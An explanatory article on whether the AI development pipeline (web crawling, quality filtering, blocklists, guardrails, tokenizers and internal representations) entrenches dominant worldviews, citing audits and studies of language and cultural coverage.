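# Whether AI development locks in dominant worldviews, and how that could be reversed

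## What it means for AI development to lock in a worldview

A worldview is a connected set of assumptions about what exists, what is true and what is good. It is locked in when it dominates, alternatives have shrunk, and changing it has become difficult or impossible. The concern is that the methods people use to build artificial intelligence (AI) can entrench one group's worldview in this way. Discussion centres on large language models (LLMs), which learn to produce text from enormous collections of writing and power chatbots such as ChatGPT. Linguists and AI ethicists raised the worry about social attitudes in 2021, and researchers in human–computer interaction have since extended it to more basic assumptions about what kinds of things exist.

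A picture of a tree illustrates the newer version. Nava Haghighi, a doctoral student in computer science at Stanford, asked ChatGPT for one. She had imagined a tree with roots, but ChatGPT drew a lone trunk with spreading branches. When she added that she was from Iran, it drew a tree in a desert with stereotyped Iranian patterns, still without roots. Asking in Persian did not produce roots either. They appeared only when she began the prompt by stating that everything in the world is connected. *Ontologies in Design* (Haghighi, Landay and colleagues, 2025) prints the four images side by side, and *When AI Imagines a Tree* (2025), an article from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI), tells the story behind them.

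Four images are too few to show how often the model leaves out roots, and the last prompt came close to asking for them. The model may also omit roots because they are underground, where a person looking at a tree doesn't see them. Still, the example shows that the model could draw roots but did not do so by default. Information about the user's nationality changed the scenery without changing the underlying idea of a tree.

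### Ontology and values

Haghighi and her co-authors use the tree to separate two parts of a worldview, values and ontology. Values are judgements about what is good, right or important. Ontology determines what kinds of things exist and where one thing ends and another begins. They count matters of selection and emphasis as questions of value, such as which landscape the tree stands in and whether an Iranian needlework style ever appears among the pictures. Whether a tree includes its roots is a question of ontology, and so is whether it is an individual organism or part of a network in which trees and fungi exchange water, carbon and nitrogen.

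A developer can correct a model's values without changing its ontology. Someone reviewing the values of a therapy chatbot might look for identities that it ignores or censors. To review its ontology, they would also consider whether healing is something that happens to a person or something a community does together. Training a model to give more collectivist answers would change its values, but it could still treat people as separate biological individuals who happen to cooperate.

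The same researchers asked GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Microsoft Copilot and Google Bard 14 questions, once each. When asked what a human is, Bard replied that no single answer holds across all cultures. But every definition the chatbots offered started from the biological individual, and Bard mentioned humans as interconnected beings only after the researchers explicitly asked for non-Western views. The researchers call the exercise a thought experiment, not an audit, and all four systems are now old.

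Mushkani (2026), in *AI Pluralism and the Worlds It Misses*, points out that people may experience the same street as infrastructure, memory, commerce, refuge or surveillance, while a computer-vision benchmark gives it a label such as "safe" or "inclusive". Conventional bias checks look for labels that are wrong, or wrong more often for some groups, but take the list of labels for granted. Mushkani calls the use of an unjustified list "ontological flattening", because the system turns a contested meaning into a fixed category and the people affected have no standing to challenge it. In practice, ontology and values overlap. For example, a rule that "harm" covers damage to a river as well as to a person expresses a view of both what can be harmed and what matters.

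### The development pipeline

An AI system is built in a sequence of steps, called the development pipeline, and people make consequential choices at each one. The Allen Institute for AI's Olmo 3 model family is a convenient example because the accompanying paper, *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025), documents every stage, and the developers released the data along with the finished models.

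Developers first decide which text to collect, which leaves out anything that nobody wrote down or made accessible to their software. They then use quality filters, which are rules or classifiers, to select the documents they keep. A tokenizer splits the text into units called tokens, usually words or pieces of words, and its designers determine which strings get their own token. The Olmo team drew a training mix of about 6 trillion tokens from a pool of about 9 trillion, which meant deciding how much weight to give each kind of source.

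Pretraining comes next and uses most of the computing time. The model learns to predict each token in the corpus from the ones before it. For a text with tokens x₁ to x_T, training adjusts the model's internal numbers, called parameters, to minimize −Σ log p(x_t | x₁, …, x_{t−1}). This sum falls as the model gives higher probability to the tokens that came next in the text, so common patterns in the corpus influence the model more than rare ones. The result is a base model, which can continue a piece of text but does not reliably behave like an assistant.

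Everything after that is post-training. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the model imitates example answers, and somebody has to decide what a good answer looks like. In preference optimization, the model is trained to make the preferred of two answers to the same prompt more likely, and developers have to choose who compares the answers. They can first train a reward model on human comparisons and use it to score new answers, or they can train on the pairs directly, which is called direct preference optimization (DPO). Nobody compared individual answers for the version of Olmo 3 that reasons step by step. The team took each "preferred" answer from Qwen 3 32B, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba, and each "rejected" one from a much smaller Qwen model, assuming that the larger model reasons better. A last round of reinforcement learning rewarded answers that passed automatic checks. For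 open-ended chat, the check was a score from Qwen 3 32B, used as an automated judge.

Developers evaluate a model against benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule, and whoever picks the benchmarks decides which abilities count as progress. Benchmarks also guide decisions long before the model is finished. The Olmo team built a benchmark suite to guide its pretraining decisions, using small trial models, so the benchmarks helped determine what the final model learned from. At deployment, a company chooses the instructions, interface and surrounding software through which people use the model.

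### The thesis and its four claims

According to Stanford HAI's summary of the research, each of these stages embeds assumptions that become "increasingly difficult to change once implemented". Haghighi warns that AI development "risks codifying dominant ontological assumptions as universal truths". Shared code is one way this can happen. If programmers write a simplified theory of human memory into a software library and others build on it, people can start to treat the theory as fact.

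That thesis combines four claims:

- Assumptions enter AI systems at every stage of development.
- Those assumptions favour dominant groups.
- The systems reduce the variety of answers, styles or views, a fall known as homogenization.
- The result resists reversal.

The claim that assumptions enter AI systems is the easiest of these to establish, since no system could do without them. Mushkani accepts that computation needs categories and compression, and regards them as legitimate when developers limit the system's scope, document their reasons, record dissent and let affected people seek changes. *From Bias to Positionality* (2026) goes further and rejects the word "bias" for language models, because it implies a neutral reference point that does not exist for cultural material. On this view, every model reflects some position, and identifying that position does not show whom it benefits.

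Two cases show that a model can have built-in assumptions without favouring the powerful. Mushkani describes a project in which 30 community organizations took part in a two-year process to define good public space. Workshops reduced the participants' 634 concepts to six criteria, including safety, comfort and invitingness, and majority votes turned 37,710 image comparisons into training pairs for DPO. The resulting model had a definite idea of public space that came from local groups. In an experiment by He and colleagues, discussed in *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (2026), several independently trained models applied the written principles that Anthropic uses in training and disagreed about what counts as humanity's benefit in 85% of scenarios. Each model had settled on some interpretation of the phrase, but the interpretations did not lean in the same direction.

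Favouring a dominant group and reducing variety can also occur separately. If one widely used model leaned towards American opinion, another towards Chinese official positions and a third towards its owner's politics, each would favour somebody powerful, but users would still find real differences between them. Variety can also fall without any group gaining much. *The Homogenizing Effect of Large Language Models on Human Expression and Thought* (2025) attributes lost variety partly to next-token prediction itself, which favours likely continuations and smooths over outliers. But a model that minimised the pretraining loss perfectly would reproduce the proportions in its corpus. The narrowing arises when models learn rare patterns badly, or when the software that generates text prefers the likeliest tokens. For example, if 30% of the lighthouse stories in a corpus call the keeper Tom and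 no other name passes 10%, a system that always picks the likeliest name will call every keeper Tom. *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* therefore uses separate terms for uniform readings of a contested concept ("monoculture") and uniform readings that privilege one group's outlook ("hermeneutic capture").

A loss of variety may warn of lock-in but does not amount to it, since the next model release might restore what was lost. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (2025), which defines lock-in more narrowly as the entrenchment of confident false beliefs in a population, found in simulations that diversity falls before lock-in occurs. Evidence of lock-in has to show that a change is hard to reverse. *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* gives the example of a translator's model that renders a deliberately ambiguous phrase with one fixed meaning. If later editions copy it, readers and scholars come to depend on that reading,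 and the question becomes harder to reopen. Economists use the term path dependence for this process, in which early choices make later alternatives harder to adopt. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) borrows the idea from Brian Arthur, who showed that early chance events can fix a system's course. A locked-in worldview therefore need not have belonged to a dominant group at the start.

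The research behind the tree example is mainly about how assumptions enter, with some suggestive material on whom they favour. It doesn't test whether they persist. Haghighi and colleagues name the lack of any tracking over time as a primary limitation, so the thesis's claim that assumptions harden needs support from elsewhere.

### What "dominant" can mean

Claims about dominant groups are hard to check until someone specifies what the group has most of. If it is text, English dominates. W3Techs' *Historical trends in the usage statistics of content languages for websites* (2026) puts English at 49.5% of websites in August 2026, with Spanish at 6.0% and German at 5.9%. But English web text is a poor guide to what most English speakers think. *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (Bender, Gebru and colleagues, 2021) argues that web text in US and UK English contains more white supremacist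 and misogynistic material than the share of people who hold such views would predict. The paper calls these views "hegemonic", a term that refers to power rather than to a majority.

How well language models handle a language depends partly on money. In *Ethical and social risks of harm from Language Models*, Weidinger and colleagues (2021) attribute the lead of English and Mandarin to a combination of large datasets, institutions that can afford the computing, and commercial incentives. Javanese has more than 80 million speakers, but at the time they knew of no systematic effort to create labelled training data for it. A company's owner can also influence a model's answers. *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* cites reports that Grok 4, from Elon Musk's company xAI, sometimes looked up Musk's posts before answering questions on divisive topics.

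Measuring dominance by number of users gives another result. TechRepublic's *India Hits 100M Weekly ChatGPT Users, Becoming OpenAI’s Second-Largest Market* reports that India had 100 million of ChatGPT's roughly 800 million weekly users in early 2026, second only to the United States. Among Indian users who state their age, those between 18 and 24 send the largest share of messages, according to OpenAI's *How India uses ChatGPT*. But a large group of users does not automatically influence what the model learns, while the people who compare answers during preference optimization do, even though they may be few. In the Olmo 3 comparisons, another company's model filled that role. A study that finds a tilt towards American opinion, or towards the views of hired raters, has therefore shown dominance in only one of these senses.

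### Value-lock

Before the work on ontology, Bender and colleagues introduced the term "value-lock" for the risk that technology built on language models "reifies older, less-inclusive understandings". Social movements deliberately change language to change what people notice. A model learns mostly from text written before such a change, so unless it is retrained, it keeps producing the older framing for everyone who uses it. In their example, as the Black Lives Matter movement grew, Wikipedia editors covered shootings of Black people more fully and quickly, and wrote and revised articles about earlier cases. A model trained before those edits would miss the connections they added. Even a newer corpus might miss movements that attract little press coverage, because they leave so few traces.

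The argument assumed that even large corporations probably could not afford to retrain often enough to keep up. Weidinger and colleagues took up the idea as "value lock-in" and concluded that developers must keep updating any model not meant to represent one community at one time. They cited experiments in which models did worse on text written after their training period. Making the models bigger did not solve this, but training them on newer text helped. The assumption about cost has since weakened. Olmo 3's 32-billion-parameter reasoning model took about 56 days to train on 1,024 processors, which Ettinger and colleagues price at $2.75 million. That figure leaves out the research that led to the training recipe, and the largest commercial models cost far more, but a big company can afford to repeat a full retraining.

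Value-lock is also a narrower worry than the thesis about ontology. It concerns outdated attitudes, and the obvious remedy for those is newer text. The assumption that a tree stops at the ground isn't outdated in that sense, and it may be as common in this year's writing as it was in 2021.

Newer text has a further weakness because models wrote some of it. *The Stochastic Parrot in the Coal Mine* (2026) connects value-lock with model collapse, the deterioration that occurs when developers train models on the output of earlier ones. Rare wording disappears first, including wording that people adopted to change how others see them.

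## Collecting and filtering the training text

Developers who want newer text usually start with Common Crawl, a non-profit that downloads web pages about once a month and gives them away. Common Crawl says its November 2026 crawl contains 2.2 billion pages. It also cites a Mozilla Foundation count in which at least 64% of 47 language models released between 2019 and 2023 were trained on filtered versions of the archive.

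Developers almost never train on the raw web crawl. They identify the language of each page, discard pages using fixed rules and word lists, score the rest with a quality classifier, delete duplicates, and decide how much of each source to use. The order varies by team. Every step except the last is meant to remove text, and several remove more from some groups of writers than from others.

### What the crawler collects

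Common Crawl's software cannot fetch the whole web, so it ranks addresses and visits the highest-ranked first. One measure it uses is harmonic centrality. For a site v, this is the sum of 1/d(u, v) over all other sites u, where d(u, v) is the number of links on the shortest path from u to v. A site that few others link to scores low regardless of its content, so small and isolated online communities are less likely to be crawled. The crawler also obeys robots.txt, a file that site owners can use to block crawlers, so some sites are missing because their owners excluded them.

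English accounts for 42% of Common Crawl's pages but only 18% of the world's speakers, according to *How Hyper-Datafication Impacts the Sustainability Costs in Frontier AI* (Wilson, Mair and colleagues, 2026). The paper also reports that on Hugging Face, where developers share datasets, English-only datasets make up 57% of the text by volume, and multilingual datasets that include English add another 30%. Chinese, Arabic and Spanish all fall well short of their share of speakers.

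Common Crawl's 42% differs from W3Techs' 49.5% because Common Crawl counts pages and W3Techs counts websites. OBDILCI's *WWW State of Multilingualism* (2026) also estimates that 15% of websites are multilingual, with an average of five languages each, so a count that assigned one language to each site would miss much of the web.

Web addresses roughly indicate where pages come from. According to Common Crawl's statistics for its 2026 crawls up to March, European domains such as .de and .fr supplied 29.7% of pages, while African domains supplied 0.61%, less than the Czech domain alone (1.1%). Some African writing must be among the 45% of pages on .com and .net addresses, which aren't tied to a region, but there would have to be a lot of it to close the gap with Europe.

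These shares have changed over time. In 2013, African domains supplied 0.19% of pages and Asian domains 0.85%. By 2026, Asia's share had risen to 8.89%. That trend is evidence against the idea that early choices become fixed, at least at this stage, but part of it comes from the crawler. Europe's share fell from 22.8% in 2012 to 6.0% in 2013, the year Common Crawl replaced its software, and was back above 25% by 2018. Europeans cannot have changed their writing habits that much, so decisions about how to crawl must have changed the figures.

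Governments are another source of text. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026) matched state media outlets to pages in FineWeb, a large English corpus that Hugging Face filters from Common Crawl. State media supplied between 0.2% and 0.6% of pages in the crawls the paper lists. Outlets classed as controlled rather than independent accounted for under 40% of those state media pages in 2013 and about 70% in late 2023. Recent crawls also contain text that models wrote or edited. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026) finds such text more often on English-only pages than on bilingual ones.

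### Language identification, rules and blocklists

The next step sorts pages by language. The detector Common Crawl uses recognizes 160 languages, whereas Wilson and colleagues counted 7,934 in the tags of Hugging Face datasets. A page in a language the detector does not recognize gets the wrong label or none, and the pipeline may then filter it with rules meant for another language or discard it.

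Language detectors disagree even on languages they cover. *Infini-News* (2026) ran two detectors over 1.36 billion news articles. They labelled similar numbers as English, 507 million and 521 million, but for small languages, particularly African and Indo-Aryan ones, one detector tended to label more articles than the other. The comparison does not show which was right, but a developer's choice of detector changes how much text those languages appear to have. In 2026, Common Crawl and its partners released CommonLID, a test set for measuring such errors in 109 languages, with more than 350,000 lines of web text labelled by community members.

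Fixed rules then remove pages that do not look like continuous prose. A typical rule discards pages with very few or very short sentences, which removes menus and lists of links but can also remove verse and chat. *PARAM-1 BharatGen 2.9B Model* (2025), which describes an Indian model, also reports removing pages with abnormal average word length. Normal word length differs between languages, so a limit tuned on English could reject ordinary writing in a language with longer words. For Arabic, *Tahakom LLM Guidelines and Recipes* (2025) acknowledges that such rules lose some informative text with irregular layouts, but describes the net effect as "strongly positive" because they remove far more noise.

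Blocklists are cruder. Google built its C4 corpus from a single 2019 Common Crawl snapshot and excluded any page that contained a term from a list of sexual vocabulary, regardless of context. A page explaining cancer screening may use the same word as a page selling pornographic videos. Dodge and colleagues documented in 2021 that such lists remove sex education, writing by gay and transgender people, and harmless mentions of body parts along with pornography.

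### Quality classifiers

A blocklist looks for bad words, while a quality classifier compares a whole page with examples of good text. Developers choose a reference set that they regard as high quality and a second set, often a random sample of the crawl, to stand for everything else. They then train a classifier to tell the two apart. GPT-3's developers used logistic regression, which gives a document d the score

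P(high quality | d) = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·x(d) + b)).

Here x(d) records which words and short phrases the document contains, w holds a weight for each of them, and b is a constant. Training raises the weights of words and phrases that are more common in the reference set than in the random sample. A document therefore scores high if its wording resembles that of the reference set. The formula has no separate term for accuracy, insight or usefulness, so the choice of reference set determines what counts as quality.

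Gururangan, Card and colleagues (2022), in *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?*, rebuilt GPT-3's filter to see whose writing it let through. Their reference set combined Wikipedia, a collection of books and OpenWebText. OpenWebText is an open copy of a corpus made from pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted. One per cent of its domains supplied 75% of its documents, with the BBC, the Guardian and the Washington Post at the top. The rebuilt filter separated reference text from random web pages with 91.7% accuracy.

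They then scored 910,000 articles from the student newspapers of 1,410 American high schools. Among opinion pieces, those about Donald Trump and the presidential election scored 35 percentage points higher than those about food, after controlling for length and pronoun use. Writing in the first or second person lowered the score by about 5 points, and doubling an article's length raised it by about 9. Newspapers from larger schools in richer, better-educated and more urban areas were more likely to score high.

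The filter was not given the schools' locations, so the link between wealth and scores must come from the text itself. Better-funded newspapers may simply read more like professional news, as the researchers had expected. The sample was also not random, since it covered only schools that used one website template. But the researchers also compared the scores with factuality ratings for news sources and with literary awards, and found that the scores did not track either, which makes them hard to defend as a general measure of good writing.

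Developers have since moved to other definitions of quality. In one popular method, they have a language model grade sample pages for educational value, then train a small classifier to reproduce the grades. Hugging Face used this method for an educational version of FineWeb, and the Tahakom developers adapted it for Arabic. The grading model's standard for what is instructive therefore shapes the corpus before pretraining begins. For example, a recipe told as a family story might well score lower than the same recipe in numbered steps.

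Chatbot answers can also serve as the reference set. *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold* (2025) tested a classifier whose reference set was OpenOrca, a collection of prompts with answers from OpenAI's models. OpenOrca's texts are shorter than typical web text, and the classifier gave shorter texts higher scores, whereas GPT-3's filter had given longer texts higher scores. The scores differed because the filters used different reference texts, and neither length is better in itself.

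In the same experiments, such filters worked mainly by removing poor text, and the pages they kept did not closely resemble the reference set. A corpus filtered against Wikipedia therefore does not closely resemble Wikipedia, which limits how much of the reference set's outlook the filter can impose. The filter disadvantages people whose writing the classifier groups with the poor text.

### Deduplication, mixing and compounding

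Deduplication deletes copies and near-copies, including the privacy policies and other boilerplate that fill much of the web. It might reduce the weight of a news agency story that hundreds of sites reprint, giving small publishers a larger share of the text. But it might also remove prayers, proverbs or legal formulas that a community repeats because the repetition matters to its members. Auditors have studied blocklists and classifiers more than deduplication, so it is unclear whether deduplication is neutral or harmful.

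In the last step, mixing, the developer can repeat scarce text or leave out some of the plentiful text. By then, earlier steps have already removed text, and modest differences at each step can add up to a large one.

Suppose that a group writes 100 of every 1,000 documents in a crawl. One filter keeps 25% of its text and 50% of everyone else's, which leaves 25 documents against 450. Another keeps 40% and 60% of what remains, which leaves 10 against 270. The group's share has gone from 10% to 10/280, or about 3.6%. In general, each filter multiplies the odds that a document comes from the group by the ratio of the two survival rates:

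(1/9) × (0.25/0.50) × (0.40/0.60) = 1/27.

The numbers are invented, and the calculation assumes that the second filter still treats the groups differently after the first has run. If both filters target the same documents, the first removes most of them and the second has less effect. A filter's severity alone does not change each group's share of the text, since a filter that discards 90% of every group's text leaves the proportions unchanged.

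A developer could restore the group to 10% by showing the model each of its 10 surviving documents three times. That would recover the group's weight but not the other 90 documents or whatever variety they contained. Developers also repeat text in languages that have little of it. *Toward Cross-Lingual Quality Classifiers for Multilingual Pretraining Data Selection* (2026) trained models on the best-scoring 10% or 20% of each language's pages. Most languages had enough text left for the model to see each token at most twice, but Arabic had too little, so its filtered text was replicated ten times at the 10% setting and five times at the 20% setting.

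### An audit of filters and guardrails

Real data on how much text about different groups survives filtering is hard to find. In *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models*, Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues (2026) took 102,727 English documents from a 2024 crawl and picked out sentences that mention a person's gender or regional origin. They ran four filters that developers use to clean training text and three guardrails, which are models that screen a chatbot's inputs and outputs after release. The table gives the percentage of sentences that each system flagged, for mentions of cisgender people, transgender people and people from two regions.

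| System | What it is | Cisgender | Transgender | Western Europe | Central America |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hatebase | list of slurs | 5.7 | 3.5 | 15.1 | 0.2 |
| Shutterstock list | sexual-vocabulary blocklist | 48.5 | 76.8 | 46.4 | 99.3 |
| Dolma | toxicity classifier | 23.0 | 20.5 | 29.0 | 8.1 |
| HateBERT | abusive-language classifier | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.0 | 0.4 |
| Llama-Guard | guardrail from Meta | 21.5 | 38.1 | 6.5 | 95.9 |
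| MD-Judge | guardrail from academic researchers | 33.0 | 48.1 | 26.9 | 65.9 |
| Qwen3Guard | guardrail from Alibaba | 43.6 | 68.3 | 37.9 | 98.7 |

All three guardrails flagged transgender and Central American mentions more often, although they come from different organizations with different definitions of harm. Among the filters, the gap comes almost entirely from the Shutterstock list, the same kind of blocklist that C4 used. Hatebase flagged transgender mentions less often than cisgender ones, Dolma showed little difference, and HateBERT flagged almost nothing. The paper's conclusion that all the systems over-flag marginalized groups is stronger than its figures support.

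The percentages are also easy to misread because they cover only sentences that at least one of the four filters flagged. Suppose the filters flag ten of 1,000 sentences about a group. If the Shutterstock list flags nine of those ten, its rate is 90%, although it flagged less than 1% of the sentences about the group. The 99.3% for Central America therefore means that nearly all the flagged sentences mentioning Central Americans contained sexual vocabulary, not that the list would remove nearly everything about the region. Some of those sentences may come from adult advertising, which appears among the paper's examples.

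The regional samples are also small. Only 9,975 sentences mention any region, and seven of the 17 regions have fewer than 50 sentences each.

To compare the systems with human judgement, two linguistics students each read 500 of the sentences and decided whether to remove them. They would have kept 88.5% of the text that filters flagged and 91.3% of the text that guardrails flagged. One sentence that Dolma flagged describes how doctors examine a wart, and an annotator wanted to keep it for people who have the condition. The students agreed 85% of the time, though their agreement was only moderate after allowing for chance (κ = 0.46). The researchers had chosen many sentences on which the systems disagreed, so the 88.5% is not an error rate for filtering in general, but it does show that many individual decisions are hard to defend once somebody reads the sentence.

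The filters let other problems through. Among sentences that none of them flagged, MD-Judge marked 2,948 as toxic or demeaning, and the categories Llama-Guard flagged most often were intellectual property and privacy, which none of the four filters covers.

### What remains in a finished corpus

If filters erased whole cultures, the finished corpus should have gaps in its cultural coverage. Al Ghussin, Gavaller and colleagues (2026), in *FineWeb-CLaR*, looked for such gaps in all 30.9 billion documents of FineWeb and its multilingual successor, FineWeb-2. They tried to infer each document's region from its web address and succeeded for 25.6% of documents. They also sorted topics into 14 cultural categories, such as knowledge, values and social relations.

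Pairing the categories with 19 world regions gave 266 combinations, each with at least 50 documents. The amounts differed between regions by a factor of more than 100. Broken down further by language and country, British English had 1.33 billion documents, while Chichewa in Malawi had 546.

An earlier version of the analysis found that the Caribbean lacked adequate coverage in every category. The gap disappeared when the researchers replaced a sample of about one-fiftieth of English FineWeb with the full corpus. Much of the Caribbean text was in English, so the sample had left out much of it. Language is a poor proxy for region, and a developer who reduces the share of English to make room for other languages could repeat the mistake.

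The full result counts against the strongest version of the erasure argument. FineWeb's filters kept some web text about every broad topic in every large region, so developers who want more of it have documents to start from. The result is much weaker evidence about whether a model will learn from that text, because fifty documents among billions contribute almost nothing to the pretraining loss.

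The presence of text also doesn't show who wrote it, because the region labels describe web addresses rather than authors. In 34% of the language-and-region combinations whose topics the researchers modelled, more than half the documents came from a single domain. In 83 combinations, every document came from one site, typically a multilingual portal or a machine-translated content farm.

The topic labels are even less reliable. When two people sorted a sample of topics by hand, the automatic labels matched their agreed answer only 22.4% of the time, and the two had often disagreed at first. Al Ghussin and colleagues therefore call the cultural results exploratory, though the finding that every combination has some text held up when they simulated labelling errors. Even perfect labels would be too broad to show the assumptions behind a text. One text about trees in a given region could describe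 them as separate organisms and another as parts of a network, and both would be counted under "Knowledge" for that region.

### The case for filtering

Most developers would argue that unfiltered text makes worse models. Gururangan and colleagues largely agree, since raw crawls are full of boilerplate, stray code, pornography and hate speech. The more a model trains on cookie notices, the less it learns about everything else, including minority cultures. *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold* also supports this view, since its filters improved performance by discarding poor text.

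That finding also weakens the case for any particular filter. If the benefit comes from removing junk, developers can get it without favouring text that sounds like a newspaper or a chatbot. They could set a separate threshold for each language or region, or check a sample of rejected pages with people who know the community. Stranisci and colleagues suggest that anyone who releases a blocklist also publish how often it flags different groups.

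Whether a filter works also depends on the test. Developers usually choose filters that raise benchmark scores, but a benchmark can miss what was lost in filtering. *FineVision* (2025), a project on models that handle images and text, cites a 2024 experiment in which restricting training data to English captions raised scores on Western-centred benchmarks but made models worse at understanding other cultures and at recognizing images from poorer households. In *FineVision*'s own tests, training on data selected by several quality filters gave no better results than training on the unfiltered data, although its developers limit that conclusion to their own scoring method.

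Filtering is also one of the easier decisions to reverse. Common Crawl does not alter its archives, so a developer can return to pages that an earlier filter rejected and train the next model on them. Gaps in the crawl take longer to fill. In December 2024 Common Crawl began asking speakers of languages other than English to submit web addresses for its crawler to visit, and it later asked native speakers to check the submissions.

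## Tokenizers, networks and agent designs

After developers choose a corpus, they need a tokenizer to split it into pieces and a neural network to learn from them. Other programmers later build software around the finished model. Assumptions can enter at each of these stages, and some are far easier to change than others.

### How a tokenizer gets its vocabulary

Most developers build their tokenizers with byte-pair encoding. The procedure starts with single bytes, the units in which computers store characters. It repeatedly merges the most frequent pair of neighbouring units in a sample of text into a new token, until the vocabulary reaches a chosen size, about 130,000 to 260,000 tokens in most current models. In a mostly English sample, "t" and "h" merge early, then "th" and "e", so "the" soon becomes a single token. Letter sequences from a language that is rare in the sample are seldom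 merged, so its words remain split into smaller tokens.

In *The Tokenizer Tax Across 24 European Languages*, Ovcharov (2026) found that the tokenizer of Meta's Llama 3.3 splits the Ukrainian word for "responsibility", *відповідальність*, into four tokens, while DeepSeek V3's splits it into eight and Qwen3's into nine. Llama 3.3 and DeepSeek V3 have vocabularies of about the same size, but Llama's appears to contain more pieces of Ukrainian words.

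Dividing the number of tokens that a text needs in some language by the number that its English version needs gives the language's token premium:

P(language) = N(language) / N(English).

Suppose a sentence takes 20 tokens in English and 60 in another language, so P = 3. Companies that sell access to models usually charge per token. At $2 per million tokens, a million such sentences cost $40 in English and $120 in the other language. A model can also process only a limited number of tokens at once, called its context window. A window of 120,000 tokens holds 6,000 of the English sentences but only 2,000 of the others.

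Long conversations can widen the gap, because software often resends the whole history at every turn and some companies charge more for long inputs. *The Invisible Language Tax* (Serval, 2026) simulated a conversation at the prices of Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, which double above 200,000 tokens. The French version crossed that threshold at turn 29 and the English one at turn 41. Between those turns, each French turn cost 2.8 times as much as the English one, although French needed only 1.41 times as many tokens.

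Serval also measured premiums on about 2,000 professionally translated news sentences, using the tokenizers of widely used 2026 models. The GPT-5 family and other models use OpenAI's o200k, and Tekken belongs to the French company Mistral.

| Tokenizer | French | Chinese (simplified) | Hindi | Tahitian | Khmer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o200k | 1.36 | 1.26 | 1.61 | 2.08 | 3.24 |
| Llama 3 | 1.58 | 1.31 | 2.63 | 2.35 | 8.50 |
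| Qwen3 | 1.56 | 1.03 | 4.56 | 2.34 | 6.27 |
| DeepSeek | 1.55 | 0.95 | 2.90 | 2.36 | 6.46 |
| Gemma 3 | 1.41 | 1.09 | 1.34 | 2.22 | 2.43 |
| Tekken | 1.31 | 1.40 | 1.84 | 2.27 | 14.32 |

The two Chinese tokenizers, Qwen3's and DeepSeek's, need about as many tokens for Chinese as for the same text in English, and Mistral's has the lowest ratio of French to English tokens. Developers seem to favour their own languages, while Khmer needs many more tokens than English in almost every tokenizer. A tokenizer can have an ordinary ratio and still use many tokens overall. Anthropic's fifth-generation Claude tokenizer has an ordinary French-to-English ratio of 1.45, but it splits all text into smaller pieces and needs about 84,000 tokens for English text that the others encode in 52,000 to 54,000.

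A language's share of the sample explains part of the disparity. When Serval trained small tokenizers on proceedings of the European Parliament, the premium for French fell from about 1.82 with no French in the sample to 1.17 with 25%. Adding more French improved its tokenization only a little further and made the tokenization of English worse.

Equal shares would not give languages equal token counts, however. Arnett, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining and Mitigating Crosslingual Tokenizer Inequities*, trained about 7,000 tokenizers for 97 languages, each on a single language. Even with the same amount of text and the same vocabulary size, some languages needed far more tokens than others for the same content. One reason is that most tokenizers split text at spaces and never merge across them, and languages differ in how many spaces they use. Allowing tokens to span several words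 and choosing a separate vocabulary size for each language both narrowed the differences.

It is less clear how much a high premium harms a model's answers. Serval cites a study of 16 African languages in which splitting words into more pieces predicted lower accuracy, while Arnett and colleagues cite experiments in English that found no such link. In any case, a premium is evidence of unequal cost but not of a particular outlook, because a Khmer speaker could pay three times as much for an answer that still reflects Khmer ideas well.

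### Why a vocabulary is hard to replace

Each token has its own row of numbers, called an embedding, in the model's first layer. The model learns these rows together with its later layers during pretraining. If a developer swaps the tokenizer afterwards, the row that stood for "tree" might now belong to a fragment of a Khmer word, and the later layers will still process that fragment as "tree". The developer then has to retrain at least the embeddings and risks making the model worse.

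Adding tokens to an existing vocabulary is less disruptive than replacing it but may achieve little. Serval added 24,269 French tokens to Qwen3's tokenizer, which lowered the French premium only from 1.56 to 1.43. Researchers have developed methods for moving a trained model to a new vocabulary, but doing so still takes substantial work.

Developers can adopt a better tokenizer when they pretrain a new model, and some have. *Inherited Weights* (Câmara, 2026) compared tokenizers on the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. Bengali's premium fell from 6.9 on an older tokenizer to 1.69 on o200k, which OpenAI released in 2024. Câmara also cites *Measuring the Tokenization Premium* (2026), an audit of programming lessons that found a similar premium of 1.56 for Bengali on o200k. Progress has been uneven, since Amharic's premium fell only from 10.0 to 6.8 and Yorùbá's from 5.5 to 3.1. A vocabulary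 persists within a model and its descendants, but this is weak evidence that the disparity is permanent.

Designing a tokenizer around another language can also shift the disadvantage to other languages. A tokenizer built for Portuguese needed fewer tokens than six widely used ones for 11 of 13 Latin-alphabet languages of the Global South. But in other scripts, it replaced up to half of the text with a marker for "unknown".

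### Whether models work in English internally

The network turns each token into a long list of numbers, called a hidden state, and revises it layer by layer before predicting the next token. If models converted every language into English between these layers, English might influence answers that contain no English words. Researchers have looked for signs of this conversion in the hidden states.

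One method, the logit lens, applies the model's last step to an earlier layer. For a hidden state h at some layer, it computes

p = softmax(W · norm(h)),

where norm rescales h, W is the matrix that gives every token in the vocabulary a score, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. The most probable token is what the model would produce if it stopped at that layer.

Schut, Gal and Farquhar (2025), in *Do Multilingual LLMs Think In English?*, gave Llama 3.1 70B the start of a French sentence about a boat sailing smoothly. The model wrote *eau*, but the English word "water" appeared in its middle layers first. They then had four models generate sentences and measured how often this happened. In Mandarin, the English equivalent appeared first for 71% of words in Gemma 2 27B, 69% in Mixtral 8x22B, 55% in Llama 3.1 70B and 41% in Aya 23 35B. Aya was trained on the most languages and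 was the only one of the four that the researchers list as trained on Mandarin. English equivalents appeared first more often for nouns and verbs than for grammatical words.

Schut and colleagues also pushed sentences towards a topic by adding a vector to the models' hidden states. The vector could be, for example, the difference between the states for "love" and "hate". When a model was writing in a language other than English, vectors computed from English text generally worked better than vectors computed from text in that language. This is stronger evidence than the logit lens alone, because it shows that the English vectors affect the output.

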